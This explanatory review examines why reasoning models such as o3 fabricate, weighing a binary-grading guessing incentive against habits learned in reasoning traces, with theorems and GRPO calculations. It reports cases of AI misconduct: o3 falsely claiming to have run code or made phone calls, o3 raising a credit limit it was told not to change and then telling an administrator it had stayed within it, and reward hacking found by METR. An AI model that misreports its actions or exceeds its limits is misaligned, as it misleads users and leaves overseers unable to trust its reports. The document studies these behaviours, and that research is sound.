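# Do reasoning models fabricate because binary grading rewards guessing?

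## What reasoning models fabricate, and two explanations for it

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model can use it to try an approach, switch to another and catch its own mistakes.

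Reasoning models do well at mathematics and programming, but they also fabricate, meaning they state things as fact without any basis. Most of the literature calls this hallucination. It is an old problem in language models, and better reasoning did not eliminate it. In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) released o3 and the smaller o4-mini with a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts about people, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33%, against 16% for the older o1. It also got more answers right, 59% against 47%. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, and left the cause to further research. The company has since taken o3 out of production, but researchers still disagree about the cause.

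Two competing explanations for why reasoning models fabricate both start from the reward that developers use in training. The guessing-incentive explanation is that models fabricate because training and tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess is always worth making. The trace-habit explanation is that models write false statements in their reasoning traces, nobody penalizes them for it, and the habit carries over into their answers.

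### How a reward for right answers works

A developer first trains a language model to imitate text, a stage called pretraining, and then adjusts it in further stages called post-training. For a reasoning model, the most relevant kind of post-training here is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning is outcome-based if the grader scores only the final result and ignores the steps that led to it. This method suits mathematics and code because a program can compare a final number with an answer key or run code against tests.

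One widely used algorithm, GRPO, works by comparison within a group. As Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, describe it, the model answers the same question several times, and GRPO reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. Two are correct, five are wrong, and in one the model writes that it does not know. The grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a push of +0.75 and every other attempt a push of −0.25. (The standard version also divides by the spread of the group's scores, which changes the size of the pushes but not their direction.)

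This kind of scoring is called binary grading. Abstention means saying "I don't know" or that a question cannot be answered. In the example, training treats the abstention exactly like the five wrong answers. So training does not favor abstaining over a wrong answer, while a guess might have been right.

The push also applies to the whole attempt, including the trace. If the trace in one of the two correct attempts contained the sentence "I ran this in Python and it checks out", and the model had no access to Python, that false sentence would still get +0.75 because the answer is right. The guessing-incentive explanation is about what happened to the abstention in this example, and the trace-habit explanation is about what happened to the Python sentence.

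Outcome rewards can also reinforce unfounded claims directly. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a model that must judge whether a program is correct. If the model says the program has a bug and supplies an input that triggers it, the grader can confirm this. If the model says the program is correct, the grader can only run tests, which can't prove the absence of bugs. So a model that answers "correct" is rewarded even when the program has a bug that the tests miss. Outcome rewards therefore encourage bluffing more when the grader can check less of the result.

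Binary grading matters outside training too. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks score an abstention as a failure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who bluff on written exams because a blank answer earns nothing.

### Guessed facts, unanswerable questions and false claims of action

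The word "hallucination" covers behaviours that may well have different causes, and much of the argument over the two explanations is muddled because people are thinking of different behaviours.

The most familiar kind of fabrication is the guessed fact, where a right answer exists but the model doesn't have it and gives a specific answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. DeepSeek's R1, the only reasoning model of the three, gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and dated it to Harvard in 2005. The dissertation has a different title and dates from 2001. The two ordinary language models, from OpenAI and Meta, also got both the title and the year wrong, so this kind of guessing is not limited to reasoning models. Telling a model to answer only if it knows does not reliably prevent guessing either. When the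 same researchers gave that instruction to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and asked for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Other questions have no right answer that the model could give. For example, someone may have deleted a number needed to solve a word problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, mention impossible questions and birthdays that appear in no record, and point out that such questions will remain however good models get at searching the web. In practice, impossible questions often come from users who don't know they are impossible. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, a blog post by thezvi that collects users' complaints about o3, one user describes spending about 90 minutes getting help with a fairly mundane software task. The model supplied nonexistent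 interface details and documentation for nonexistent functions, and gave a corrected version each time the user objected. The task turned out to be impossible. Unlike a guessed fact, these answers had no chance of being right, which matters for any explanation based on the reward a guess can earn.

A false claim of action is a model's statement that it did something it did not do. In an example from the same post, a user called Davidad was looking for a place to get oatmeal, and o3 claimed to have made multiple phone calls within eight seconds to confirm a Blue Bottle café's daily routine. It had made no calls, and it had also invented the details of the routine. Those details are guessed facts, but a gap in the model's knowledge of the world would not lead it to report phone calls. An answer key would not expose the false claim either, because a grader checking whether the café serves oatmeal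 has no reason to check whether the model called.

These categories sometimes overlap. Another user in the post asked o3 how likely an alternate candidate for a Fulbright grant is to be promoted to a stipend. It answered about one in three, and when the user asked for sources, it cited private chats and in-person question sessions, among other things. This is probably a guessed fact supported by a false claim of action.

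Deliberate concealment is a related case. OpenAI's system card describes tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. In one test, o3 had a limit of 100 computing credits and an instruction not to change it. It raised the limit to 500 and, when an administrator asked, reported that it had stayed within the original limit. But Apollo gives the model a goal and strongly nudges it to pursue that goal, so the false report in that test served a purpose, while the imaginary phone calls had no obvious purpose.

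### Transluce's tests of a pre-release o3

The study that presents both explanations together, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, examines the model's false claims to have taken actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, had early access to o3 and published the study in April 2025.

People chatting with o3 first noticed that it claimed to have run code to get its answers, although it had no tool for running code in these conversations. Transluce then used automated investigators, which are language models instructed to converse with another model and draw out a particular behaviour. They produced far more conversations than human testers could have held. In 71 of the transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside the chat, and to have copied the results into its reply.

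Transluce ran the automated investigators on three OpenAI reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and the pre-release o3) and two of the company's non-reasoning models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1). The reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than the other two did. Transluce warned against reading the rates as general scores for truthfulness. The rates measure how easily an investigator can draw out one kind of false claim by steering the conversation towards it, not how often ordinary users will encounter it. The search also started from behaviour that people had noticed in o3, so it may have drawn false claims from o3 more easily than from the other four models.

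The complaints in thezvi's post concern the released o3, which suggests that fabrication was not just a fault of an unfinished model. One user, Peter Wildeford, counted three outright inventions in about ten hours of use, including a sentence in a draft email that said he had done something he had not. The post gives no idea of the rate, because people post the striking cases, but it does show that users of the released model ran into fabrication without an investigator pushing for it.

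Transluce offered several hypotheses about the cause. Some concern factors that reasoning models share with other language models:

- Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. There is independent evidence of this in o3. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, found attempts at it in roughly 1% of the tasks it gave the model, according to OpenAI's system card.
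- Sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. A user who asks whether the model checked its result would presumably like the answer to be yes.
- Distribution shift, where a model meets conditions in use that differ from those in training. OpenAI built o3 to run Python in the middle of its reasoning, and Transluce tested it without Python. "I ran the code" might have been a true sentence in the setting the model was used to.

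None of these alone explains why the reasoning models did worse, although distribution shift might if those models had more training with tools. Transluce's other hypotheses apply only to reasoning models.

The first hypothesis is that rewarding only correct answers may encourage blind guessing. A model that cannot solve a problem earns nothing for admitting it, so it loses nothing by guessing. The second is that training may never have penalized imagined tool use in the trace. If a model writes that it is running code, makes up the output and still reaches the right answer, an outcome reward does not penalize the fabrication. These are early versions of the guessing-incentive explanation and the trace-habit explanation.

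Transluce's remaining hypothesis, which fits neither explanation, is that the models fabricate because they have lost their earlier reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models discard the trace between turns of a conversation, so when a user asks in the next message how the model got its result, it cannot report what it did. It can admit this or make up a plausible account. This would explain why o3 invents a history when questioned, and it requires only a missing record and some reluctance to admit that, rather than a bad habit from the trace. The hypothesis explains much less about false claims in the first reply, because the trace is still there when the model writes it.

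Transluce did not test these hypotheses against one another, and an outside lab could hardly have done so without control over how OpenAI trains its models. Comparing the five models does not settle the matter either, because the reasoning models differ from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in their outcome rewards, in having traces, and in losing those traces between turns. All three hypotheses specific to reasoning models predict the gap that Transluce found.

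### Where the two explanations part

Both explanations attribute fabrication to outcome rewards and are easy to confuse. They differ on what the reward reinforces and where the model learns to fabricate.

Under the guessing-incentive explanation, the reward reinforces the decision to answer. Training teaches the model that answering does at least as well as abstaining, and sometimes better. The model learns to fabricate in its answers, which are what the grader scores. Kalai and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, and their version extends well beyond reinforcement learning. Developers consider benchmark scores when they choose their data, their methods and the models they release, so binary grading can shape a model even if no benchmark question appears in its training. This breadth is also a weakness in explaining reasoning models in particular, because every developer's models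 face the same benchmarks, whether they reason or not. To explain why a reasoning model would fabricate more, the argument must also assume that outcome-based reinforcement learning applies the same incentive more directly or for longer.

According to the trace-habit explanation, the model learns to fabricate in its trace, which the grader never scores, because the reward reinforces false statements made on the way to an answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes this mechanism in small reasoning models that answer questions about a passage of text. If the model misreads the passage in its trace but still answers correctly, the reward reinforces the misreading, which can then lead to false answers on other questions. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models make more false or fabricated statements in their traces after outcome-driven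 reinforcement learning, sometimes on the way to a correct answer.

This is a somewhat stronger claim than Transluce's. Transluce suggested only that nothing had discouraged models from inventing tools, in which case the behaviour could be left over from pretraining. Nie and colleagues hold that training strengthens false steps whenever the answer is right. It is unclear whether their argument extends to inventing a laptop, which differs from misreading a passage, because they define a false step as one that the passage contradicts or fails to support.

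It is fairly clear how an outcome reward could leave false statements in the trace, but the trace-habit explanation also needs them to spread to the answer, where a grader penalizes a wrong result. This is a problem for explaining guessed facts, because the grader marks the false statement itself. It is less of a problem for false claims of action, since a remark about phone calls or a laptop can sit beside a correct answer without lowering the score. The guessing-incentive explanation easily accounts for a made-up dissertation title, which might have earned a point, but it has trouble with a made-up phone call, which earns no point unless it helps to persuade the grader.

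The two explanations are compatible, because a single training run could teach a model both to answer when it should abstain and to report checks it never made.

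## Theory: why a guess beats "I don't know" under binary grading

Kalai and colleagues argued for the guessing-incentive explanation in a September 2025 preprint and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. Their argument has two steps, and they prove a result for each. First, pretraining leaves a model with errors even if every sentence it learned from was true. Second, later training could teach the model to abstain where it would otherwise err, but binary grading rewards guessing instead. How far the second result explains real models depends on what developers do with test scores, and the evidence on that is much more limited.

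### Why pretraining leaves errors

A model trained on true statements can avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by only repeating sentences from its training text. But a model that does either is bad at predicting new text, which is the purpose of pretraining.

Kalai and colleagues connect writing true statements to the task of recognizing them. Imagine a pile of statements in which half are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. A classifier has to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Statements above a certain cutoff count as valid and the rest as invalid. (The cutoff is one divided by the number of possible errors.) The theorem is then:

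error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the share of the training text and the share of the model's own output that the model rates above the cutoff. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down. The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. When both terms are small, a model that mislabels 10% of the pile will make errors in roughly 20% or more of what it writes.

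In the proof, the classifier can fail in two ways. If it labels an error valid, the model gives that error a high probability and will sometimes write it. If it labels a true statement invalid, the model gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cutoff as the training text does, so when true statements there get too little, false ones must get the rest.

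The theorem predicts few spelling mistakes, because spelling has patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. For arbitrary facts like these, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

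Counting the facts that appear only once helps estimate how much the model hasn't seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that out of ten birthday statements, eight are about Einstein and two come from obituaries of different people. The obituaries are 20% of the sample, which suggests about a 20% chance that the next birthday statement will be about someone new. The model may remember both obituaries perfectly. Its errors come from people it has never read about, because it gives dates for them about as often as the source text would, and those dates are nearly always wrong.

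The exact bound subtracts corrections that matter for small samples. With 100 million training statements, the corrections other than δ total about two percentage points, so the lower bound in the 20% example is about 18%. With one million, they total about 12 points, which makes the bound rather weak. According to Kalai and colleagues, follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts seen once.

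The bound doesn't explain every fabrication. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong, as the theory predicts. But references to books and articles also often appear many times, and models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They put letter-counting errors in the same category, since models process text in chunks of several letters. Reasoning can help with errors of this kind, though it can't recover a birthday that was never in the training text. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the reasoning model R1 spelled out the word in its trace and found the one D.

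An earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala (2024) defined a fact as anything that the source of the training documents can produce. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The newer theorem instead allows any set of statements to count as errors, as long as the training text contains none of them.

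The argument so far applies only to pretrained models, before any post-training. Kalai and colleagues stress that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could answer using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and write "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, but a developer who wants truthful answers should be willing to give up that kind of calibration in post-training. Kalai and colleagues therefore need a second argument to explain why fabrication survives post-training.

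### Observation 1

The second argument is about a test-taker that knows the grading is binary but doesn't know which answers will score 1. Kalai and colleagues state in their Observation 1 that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers will score 1.

Abstaining always scores 0. The grader accepts at least one of a finite number of plausible answers, so the test-taker's probabilities that each answer is right add up to at least 1. At least one answer must therefore have some chance of being right, which makes its expected score higher than 0. For example, a birthday has 365 possible dates (leaving out 29 February), so even with no information the best guess has at least a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

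Observation 1 holds for any language model, with or without reasoning or web search. A search engine may raise the model's chance of being right, but when the search fails, guessing still beats abstaining.

The assumption that the grader must accept some answer matters for unanswerable questions. If a question has no right answer and the model knows it, every response scores 0, so guessing gains nothing. If "this cannot be answered" earns the point, the grading is no longer binary and abstaining is the best response. But a model is often unsure whether a question has an answer. If it thinks there is even a 1% chance that some answer will earn the point, giving the most likely answer still scores better on average than abstaining. Binary grading therefore encourages a model to answer impossible questions only to the extent that it can't recognize them as impossible.

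Under binary grading, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", but the size of the gain varies widely. At 30% confidence, guessing gains 0.3 points on average, which is a lot on a benchmark where models compete over a few percentage points. A blind guess at a birthday gains less than 0.003 points on average, and an invented dissertation title gains practically nothing. Yet these are the sort of fabrications the theory is supposed to explain. The most likely explanation consistent with the theory is that models learn a general habit of answering on questions where guesses often succeed, then apply it to questions where guesses almost never do. That is plausible, but Observation 1 doesn't establish that models generalize this way.

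### How a penalty changes the best response

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when p is greater than the confidence threshold, t = L/(1 + L). When p is below t, the model does better by abstaining.

Take one question on which the model is 30% confident:

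| Penalty for an error (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Expected score for answering | Expected score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | 0 |

Binary grading is the first row. A penalty of just 1 point already makes the guess a bad bet.

The preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. Its formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3, the same value as in the *Nature* article. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

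A grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. At 30% confidence, it would expect 0.3 from answering and get 0.75 from abstaining. The two schemes lead to the same choices because they use the same scores on different scales.

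Many human exams have penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Choosing the penalty is hard because some errors do more harm than others. A made-up weight limit for an elevator is more harmful than a made-up expansion of an acronym, so no single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's Model Spec, the document describing how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but attaches no numbers. Binary grading contradicts even this ranking, because it gives no answer and a wrong answer the same score.

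### What ten benchmarks reward

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, as they stood around June 2025. Nine give no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Their tasks range from answering multiple-choice science questions to repairing software.

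The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10, so an abstention can earn partial credit. But under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could easily score below a fabricated answer. So none of the ten clearly favors an honest abstention over a fabrication.

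Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain that this can't replace giving credit for abstaining, because a model that answered every question wrong, with 0% confidence each time, would have a perfect calibration score.

The survey covers only ten benchmarks, chosen for popularity. That is arguably the right criterion, since developers care most about the scores that people look at. Some tests outside the headline leaderboards are exceptions. Many questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, have "unknown" as the correct answer, for instance when the question gives two people's religions and asks which of them planted a bomb. Anthropic has also reported a "net score", which subtracts a point for each error and so sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. The survey supports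 the claim that the best-known tests rewarded guessing in 2025, but it can't show which rewards any company used in training.

### The open-rubric proposal

Kalai and colleagues don't think that more hallucination benchmarks would solve the problem. They contrast hallucination with a chatbot's habit of starting too many replies with "Certainly". One test for that habit is enough, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. Abstaining lowers scores on the many benchmarks that use binary grading, so a developer who reduces guessing will do better on one hallucination benchmark and worse on all of those.

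They propose adding an open rubric to each question in existing benchmarks. The rubric gives the scoring rule, for example that a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the benchmark has no penalty for mistakes, the rubric includes that fact and an instruction to make a best guess.

Stating the penalty has two advantages over applying it silently. Developers are less likely to dispute its fairness, just as students are less likely to object to exam deductions they were told about in advance. It also avoids forcing one compromise between answering and abstaining on every model. A single model can do best at every stated threshold by adjusting how readily it answers, whereas under hidden penalties a model that often abstains and one that rarely does will each do well on some tests and badly on others. Evaluators can check whether a model adjusts by asking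 the same questions at several thresholds. In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues also tried a method that makes models abstain when their answers are inconsistent, which lowered ordinary accuracy on a set of factual questions but raised open-rubric scores.

They acknowledge the important weakness that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing otherwise. It would do well on open-rubric benchmarks, but someone asking it an ordinary question would see little benefit. Somebody still has to choose a default threshold for ordinary conversation, and the theory doesn't supply one.

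A ScienceAlert article objects on commercial grounds that users accustomed to confident answers would probably leave if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. The article calls 30% a conservative estimate based on the paper's analysis. The paper gives that estimate little support, since its 20% figure for birthdays is hypothetical and Kalai and colleagues don't estimate how often a chatbot would need to abstain. The article could still be right about users, in which case customer demand would give developers a reason to build models that guess even after every benchmark had changed its scoring.

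### From scores to behaviour

Observation 1 describes the best response for a test-taker who wants points, but a chatbot talking to a user isn't being graded. Binary grading can affect what the chatbot tells users only if developers train the model on binary grades or use binary scores to decide which models and methods to keep. Observation 1 doesn't show that they do either.

Kalai and colleagues assert that benchmark scores are "effectively optimized" throughout development. To show how much attention developers pay to these benchmarks, they point out that Google and OpenAI include several of them in reports on their own models. This shows that the companies care about the scores, but not how often a company rejected a more honest model because it scored lower. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI and may well have seen such decisions, but they don't document any.

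Some evidence counts against a simple version of the claim. Kalai and colleagues themselves mention that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which abstains often, is slightly less accurate on factual questions than the older o4-mini. OpenAI released it anyway, so accuracy on one benchmark evidently isn't all that decides whether a model is released. In their preprint, they also cite research showing that several post-training methods based on human or AI preferences reduce some kinds of hallucination, so post-training as a whole doesn't only encourage guessing.

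Vempala made a stronger claim in a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues. He first observed that current evaluations penalize "I don't know" as much as an error, and later said that post-training does too. The benchmark survey supports the first claim. The second is true of outcome-based reinforcement learning with a binary grader, but developers can choose another reward, and experiments that change the reward are a more direct test than any survey of benchmarks.

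Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of fabrication but don't separate them empirically. A model might fabricate because it can't retrieve a fact or because training rewarded it for answering. Naboulsi tried to separate these causes by comparing how versions of openly available models from before and after post-training answered 900 questions asking for citations in law, science and medicine. Some questions asked for well-known works, some for real but little-cited works, and some for works that don't exist.

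Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking explicitly for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models overall. A request for a longer answer did not account for the difference. Before querying any model, Naboulsi had also registered a prediction that post-training would raise fabrication most where fabricating is most tempting, but it did not.

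These results fit the guessing-incentive explanation but don't confirm it. A base model mostly continues text, while a post-trained model does what the user asks, so the post-trained model would produce more citations on request, real and fake, even if training had never rewarded guessing. Naboulsi acknowledges this and concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. The failed prediction isn't strong evidence against the explanation either, because a model that can't tell an obscure paper from a nonexistent one has the same incentive to guess at both. Naboulsi notes that showing the reward causes fabrication would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

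### Does a model choose to guess?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), subtitled "A Structural Rebuttal to OpenAI's Hallucination Thesis", rejects the incentive argument altogether. It argues that a language model works only with statistical relations between pieces of text and has no access to the world, so it can't detect when a claim has no basis and "is not choosing to guess". On this view, different rewards may change a model's surface behaviour, but no change to rewards or benchmarks can remove the cause of hallucination.

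The incentive argument doesn't require deliberate choice. If training makes high-scoring responses more likely, and guesses score higher than abstentions, the model will guess more, whether or not anything in it resembles a decision. The point about choice is still a fair criticism of the exam analogy, which makes models sound more deliberate than they may be.

Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research against the stronger part of the objection, that a model can't detect when it lacks a basis for an answer. A model's internal activity carries some information about whether its answer is accurate, and inconsistency among repeated answers can help detect hallucinations. Without any such signals, a penalty for errors could make the model abstain more often, but its abstentions would be unrelated to whether its answers would have been correct. The signals are imperfect, but an incentive to abstain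 can work as long as they are better than chance.

The *Nature* article came out four months after this rebuttal and doesn't cite it. But in a September 2025 summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues had already answered the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They said hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That answers the claim about output, but a model that abstains may still mistake fiction for fact internally, which is what *Incentives or Ontology?* seems to be about. The output matters more to a user who wants to avoid false answers.

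*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a more moderate position, holding that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some rate of hallucination and that guessing incentives amplify it. This is close to the two-step argument of Kalai and colleagues that errors originate in pretraining and persist because of grading. Vempala, however, said in his talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. A model could achieve this by abstaining whenever it might be wrong, though at some point it would be too cautious to be useful.

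### Why the theorem misses false claims of action

Observation 1 compares answers with abstentions. It doesn't compare two answers that get the same grade, so it gives a model with a correct answer no reason to include or omit a false claim that it took some action.

A false claim could earn a higher score if the grader is a person or a language model that it can impress. Kalai and colleagues mention that language-model judges sometimes mark long, incorrect responses as correct, even in mathematics. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without information about whether the cited works exist. It preferred the post-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A judge that rewards the appearance of sources might also reward the appearance of checking. But this incentive to persuade a careless judge is different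 from the incentive in Observation 1, and it would exist even if abstentions earned partial credit.

The pretraining theorem doesn't fill the gap. People often write "I ran this and it works", and it is usually true when they write it. A model can learn the sentence from accurate text and produce it where it is false. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover errors that depend on context outside the prompt and the response. Whether a model had a laptop to run code on is that kind of context.

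## Theory: what outcome rewards reinforce, and what each explanation predicts

Observation 1 compares the expected scores of guessing and abstaining, but in reinforcement learning a model learns only from the responses it writes. A calculation with GRPO, the algorithm from the first section, shows how binary grading affects abstentions. The same calculation applies to false statements in the trace, but the result is much less clear.

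### How GRPO turns grades into training

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several responses to the same question, commonly eight. In the standard version, a response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Training then makes every token (a chunk of text that a model reads or writes) in the response, including the trace, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *FIPO* (2026), which proposes a modified algorithm, points out that GRPO gives every step equal credit, regardless of what it contributed to the result.

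If two responses in a group of eight are correct, four are wrong and two are abstentions, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Response | Number in the group | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Abstention | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Dividing by the standard deviation reinforces correct answers more strongly when they are rare. A correct answer gets +2.65 if it is the only one in the group and +1.00 if half the group is correct. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in ordinary GRPO, the size of the update from a question depends on how much the group's scores vary. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, so questions that the model rarely gets right count for relatively less.

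Implementations usually also limit the size of each update and penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. Neither changes which responses score above the group's average, so the calculations here leave them out.

### Why abstentions become rarer

Training shifts the model towards answering, even though four of its six answers were wrong. Each wrong answer gets the same advantage as each of the two abstentions, −0.58, but the two correct answers raise the average advantage of the six answers to +0.19.

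Under binary grading, an abstention never has a positive advantage, whatever the other responses in the group, because it scores 0 and the group's average can't be below 0.

Bottman and Oblomkov derive a formula for how strongly a group pushes a model towards one of two kinds of response. They state it for GRPO without the division. Applied to answering and abstaining under binary grading, it becomes:

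expected push towards answering = (n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × p

Here n is the number of responses in the group, h is the probability that the model answers, and p is the probability that an answer is right. With eight responses, a model that answers three-quarters of the time and gets a third of its answers right receives a push of about 0.44. If the same model answers 99% of the time, the push is only about 0.02, because few groups contain an abstention. The push weakens as the model answers more often, but it never changes direction. The formula assumes the model chooses between answering and abstaining at the start of its response, which fits a short reply better than a long trace.

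GRPO can reinforce only responses the model samples, so a model that has stopped abstaining may not start again. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for teaching models to abstain on questions beyond their knowledge, reports an example. After a first stage of training with only binary rewards, the model never abstained. A second stage rewarded abstention, but the model still never abstained, because its sampled responses contained no abstentions to reward.

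A penalty for errors changes the outcome if it comes early enough. If the same group of eight gets 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, the advantages are +1.51, +0.30 and −0.90. Answering now has an average advantage of −0.10, so training shifts the model towards abstaining. This agrees with the 50% confidence threshold for a one-point penalty, since only a third of the model's answers were right.

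### Why unanswerable questions teach nothing directly

If a question has no right answer and the grader gives no credit for pointing this out, every response scores 0. The average is also 0, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is 0 too, but implementations such as Gao and colleagues' add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns neither to answer the question nor to abstain. *RePO* (2025) describes the same loss of signal when tasks are so hard or so easy that all the responses in a group get the same score.

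The same is true of answerable questions that the model always gets wrong. If a model guesses a birthday at random eight times, there is about a 2% chance that at least one guess is right. In the other 98% of groups, binary grading has no effect. The pressure to guess therefore comes almost entirely from questions that the model sometimes gets right. If outcome-based reinforcement learning with binary grading makes a model answer impossible questions more often, the model must have generalized from answerable ones.

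There is good reason to think such generalization happens, because all of a model's responses depend on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An update on one question therefore also changes responses to others. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, the effect depends on how similarly the two responses depend on the weights. They estimated this for a small model judging whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Training on puzzles where the statement follows shifted the model's verdicts on puzzles where it doesn't follow about as much as training on those puzzles directly. The model behaved almost as if it had a single general leaning towards one verdict.

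The effect can be drastic. In one run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small coding model only on programs with bugs. After 30 training steps, it called every correct program in the test set buggy, although it had recognized 80% of them as correct before training. In another experiment, they trained a small model on grade-school mathematics with a harsh penalty for errors. It then abstained on at least 99% of test problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

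These experiments show that a model can learn a verdict, or abstention itself, as a general habit. They don't include unanswerable questions, and the questions within each experiment are very similar. If generalization depends on similarity, outcome-based reinforcement learning should reduce abstention most on impossible questions that resemble the training questions, such as a word problem with a missing number. If abstention fell just as much on questions unlike anything in training, that would weaken the guessing-incentive explanation.

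### What the same grades do to false statements in the trace

If some of the eight traces contain the false sentence "I ran this in Python", the advantages stay the same, because the grader checks only the final answers.

If the sentence appears in one of the two correct responses and three of the six incorrect ones, it receives an advantage of +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which averages to zero. If it appears in both correct responses and three incorrect ones, its average advantage is +0.35, and training makes it more common. If it appears only in three incorrect responses, its average advantage is −0.58, and training makes it rarer.

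An outcome reward therefore reinforces only the false statements that appear in correct responses more often than in failed ones. This weakens the simplest version of the trace-habit explanation, in which a false step becomes a habit because it sometimes precedes a right answer. Training also discourages false steps when they precede wrong answers.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that if correct traces lead to right answers more often than flawed traces do, GRPO makes correct traces more common on average, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. For example, suppose half the traces are correct, and correct traces reach the right answer 40% of the time and flawed ones 10%. The average advantage is then +0.35 for correct traces and −0.35 for flawed ones.

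Wen and colleagues also tested this by comparing a model with 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. Another language model judged the traces, and a response counted as a success only if both its trace and its answer were correct. The model was more likely to produce at least one success after reinforcement learning than before, for every number of attempts they tried up to 1,024.

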